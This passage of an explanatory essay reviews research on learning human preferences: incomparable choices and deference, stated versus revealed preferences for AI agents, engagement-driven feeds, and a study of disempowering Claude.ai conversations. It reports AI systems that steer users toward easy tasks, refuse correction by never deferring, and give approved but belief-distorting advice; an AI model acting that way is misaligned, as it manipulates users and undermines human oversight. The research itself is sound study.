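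Combining the narrow models creates a problem. An assistant that has a separate reward function for each kind of task and maximises the total has a reason to steer people towards tasks that score well, for instance by persuading them to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a machine that ranks outcomes only within a given schedule of tasks and has no preference between schedules, but they say it is unclear how to build this on a large scale.

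### Letting people answer "neither"

Raters in RLHF usually have to pick one of two responses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that this forced choice can make a rational person look error-prone.

Suppose someone judges jobs by pay and free time, giving pay a weight of w and free time a weight of 1 − w. The value of w varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Job A is 3 points better than job B on pay and 2 points worse on free time. The person picks A when 3w is greater than 2(1 − w), or when w is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. A machine that assumes a single reward function will treat the other 16% of choices as mistakes. If A were better on both pay and free time, the same person would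 pick it every time.

The confusion could make a machine less likely to accept correction. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a machine that uses only its best estimate of a person's values, ignoring its uncertainty, never defers to someone who seems to make mistakes. Such a machine also never deferred in their 1,000 simulations, where it learned from 30 noisy choices.

They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn several utility functions for each person. The machine then counts one action as better than another only if the first is at least as good by every function and better by at least one. They prove that, under this rule, no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original off-switch game, because there may also be no alternative better than acting alone, and the theory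 then doesn't determine which the machine should do. If the person also makes real mistakes, the result depends on the case. Still, "incomparable" would be easy to add to a rating form as a third answer, and it would stop developers from recording a hard choice as a careless one.

### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Whatever form people's values take, a machine can get evidence about them from what people choose or what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two on the same people. It is concerned with cases like a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover, because the traveller did not think to rule it out.

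Researchers asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better. In the hard pairs, the lotteries had similar average payments and there was no obvious shortcut. A third group of pairs tested for well-known departures from standard economic theory. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could see their earlier choices and had at least a minute to write. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Each person's bonus depended on one decision, made by the participant or by an agent, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

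Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different kinds of information.

| What the AI had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The choices beat the written instructions by three percentage points. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested economic theory. An easy choice reveals little because nearly everyone makes the same one.

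The participants' written instructions could have been more useful, since Claude's were about as useful as the choices themselves. The participants' difficulty was therefore mainly in putting their preferences into words. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against the participants' 239.

Choices had the greatest advantage for people whose preferences are hard to summarise. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Standard theory rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Participants could show up to four such reversals. Among those who showed none, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and of the choices by 2.6.

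Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Their choices gave better predictions for 46% of them, their instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one agent to act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Those who picked the agent based on their instructions thought it worked better, but on average the one based on their choices did. Those who picked the agent based on their choices were right on average but greatly overestimated its advantage. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in place of Claude.

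An important limit of the experiment is that it scores both methods by what people later chose. That is reasonable for lotteries, where few people feel that their choices go against what they want. But for the person who is trying to quit coffee and lapses on three mornings out of four, an agent that always predicted coffee would score 75%, while one that relied on the person's stated wish to quit would score only 25%. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that such cases are harder to evaluate, because it may be unclear what the person truly prefers.

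### Feeds that follow clicks

Many social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to respond to them. In doing so, they treat a click or a pause as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter users agreed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the top ten tweets the platform's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. Unlike many earlier studies, this design controls for whom users chose to follow.

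The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm picks the tweets, yet users said they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets the user already agreed with.

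Later studies also found a wide gap between what people click on and what they say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order did not correlate with the platform's. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds based on stated preferences differed from an engagement feed even more than a random feed did. The stated-preference feeds showed users opposing views about as often as the engagement feed did, which eases the worry that people would ask only for agreement.

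Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content, while participants enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is some evidence against the possibility that people say they want a calmer feed and then find it dull.

### The cost of correcting an algorithm

Users can try to correct such an algorithm by ignoring what they do not want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm optimises only for total time, so it favours a captivating item over one that the user values more, such as a favourite singer's songs over the quiet music that helps them work.

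Suppose a captivating song is worth 8 to the user and a quiet one is worth 10. If skipping the captivating song once were enough to change the recommendations, it would cost the user 8 now and gain them 2 on every later occasion. With discounting, this pays only if the user's discount factor is above 0.8. If the captivating song is worth 9.5, the discount factor must be above 0.95. In general, a user can steer the algorithm only if

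1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where γ is the user's discount factor, r_b is the worth of the more valuable item and r_a that of the captivating one. Less patient users do best by giving in, and the algorithm goes on serving them what holds their attention. Shirali proves that a cheap signal, such as a "not interested" button, lowers the patience required. The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the algorithm knows the users' strategies, but it gives a clear reason for adding such buttons. They let people correct the algorithm without giving up something they would enjoy.

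### Advice that people like and later regret

What people say can also mislead, especially when they say it during a conversation with the machine. *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million real conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. One language model filtered out conversations where these risks hardly arose, such as technical ones, and another rated each risk in the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one point of a human's.

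According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe cases, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users typically asked for the responses they got. For example, they asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and the assistant gave a verdict or a complete script.

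The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values or judgement. Some of these users had sent messages that the assistant wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

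These ratings come from people who chose to give them, on one company's product, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what happened next. Even so, the results support the paper's warning about short-term satisfaction. The researchers also tested 360 invented prompts, using a model of human preferences, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so the preference model neither strongly rewarded the problem nor corrected it.

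### When to rely on choices and when on words

Choices seem to be better evidence when people understand the options, are not struggling against temptation, and find their preferences hard to describe. Attitudes to risk are a good example, and tastes in food or music may often be another. In such cases, a few well-chosen decisions can reveal more than a paragraph of instructions. Words are better evidence when a craving, a habit or a product designed to hold attention influences people's choices, or when people care about something they have had no chance to choose.

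The timing of a statement also matters. A thumbs up is a statement, but people give it in the moment, so it can have the same weakness as a click. Asking again after the consequences are known should help with messages that people come to regret. It would not help with false beliefs that people still hold, so someone has to check those against the facts.

Choices and words both become less reliable evidence of a person's preferences as the machine's influence on that person grows. If an assistant has spent months telling someone that their partner is toxic, what the person says and does will partly reflect the assistant's opinion. A machine could give more weight to what people said and did before it advised them, but it would then be slow to recognise a real change of mind.

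The hardest cases are those where choices and words conflict, as with the person who wants to quit coffee. When a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Ellis and Huang found that Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. It would often be better for an assistant to show the person the conflict. It could describe what their choices suggest, for instance that they like coffee and want it every morning, and ask them to correct the description. The lottery experiment suggests that language models can write useful descriptions like this, though it did not test how well people would correct them.
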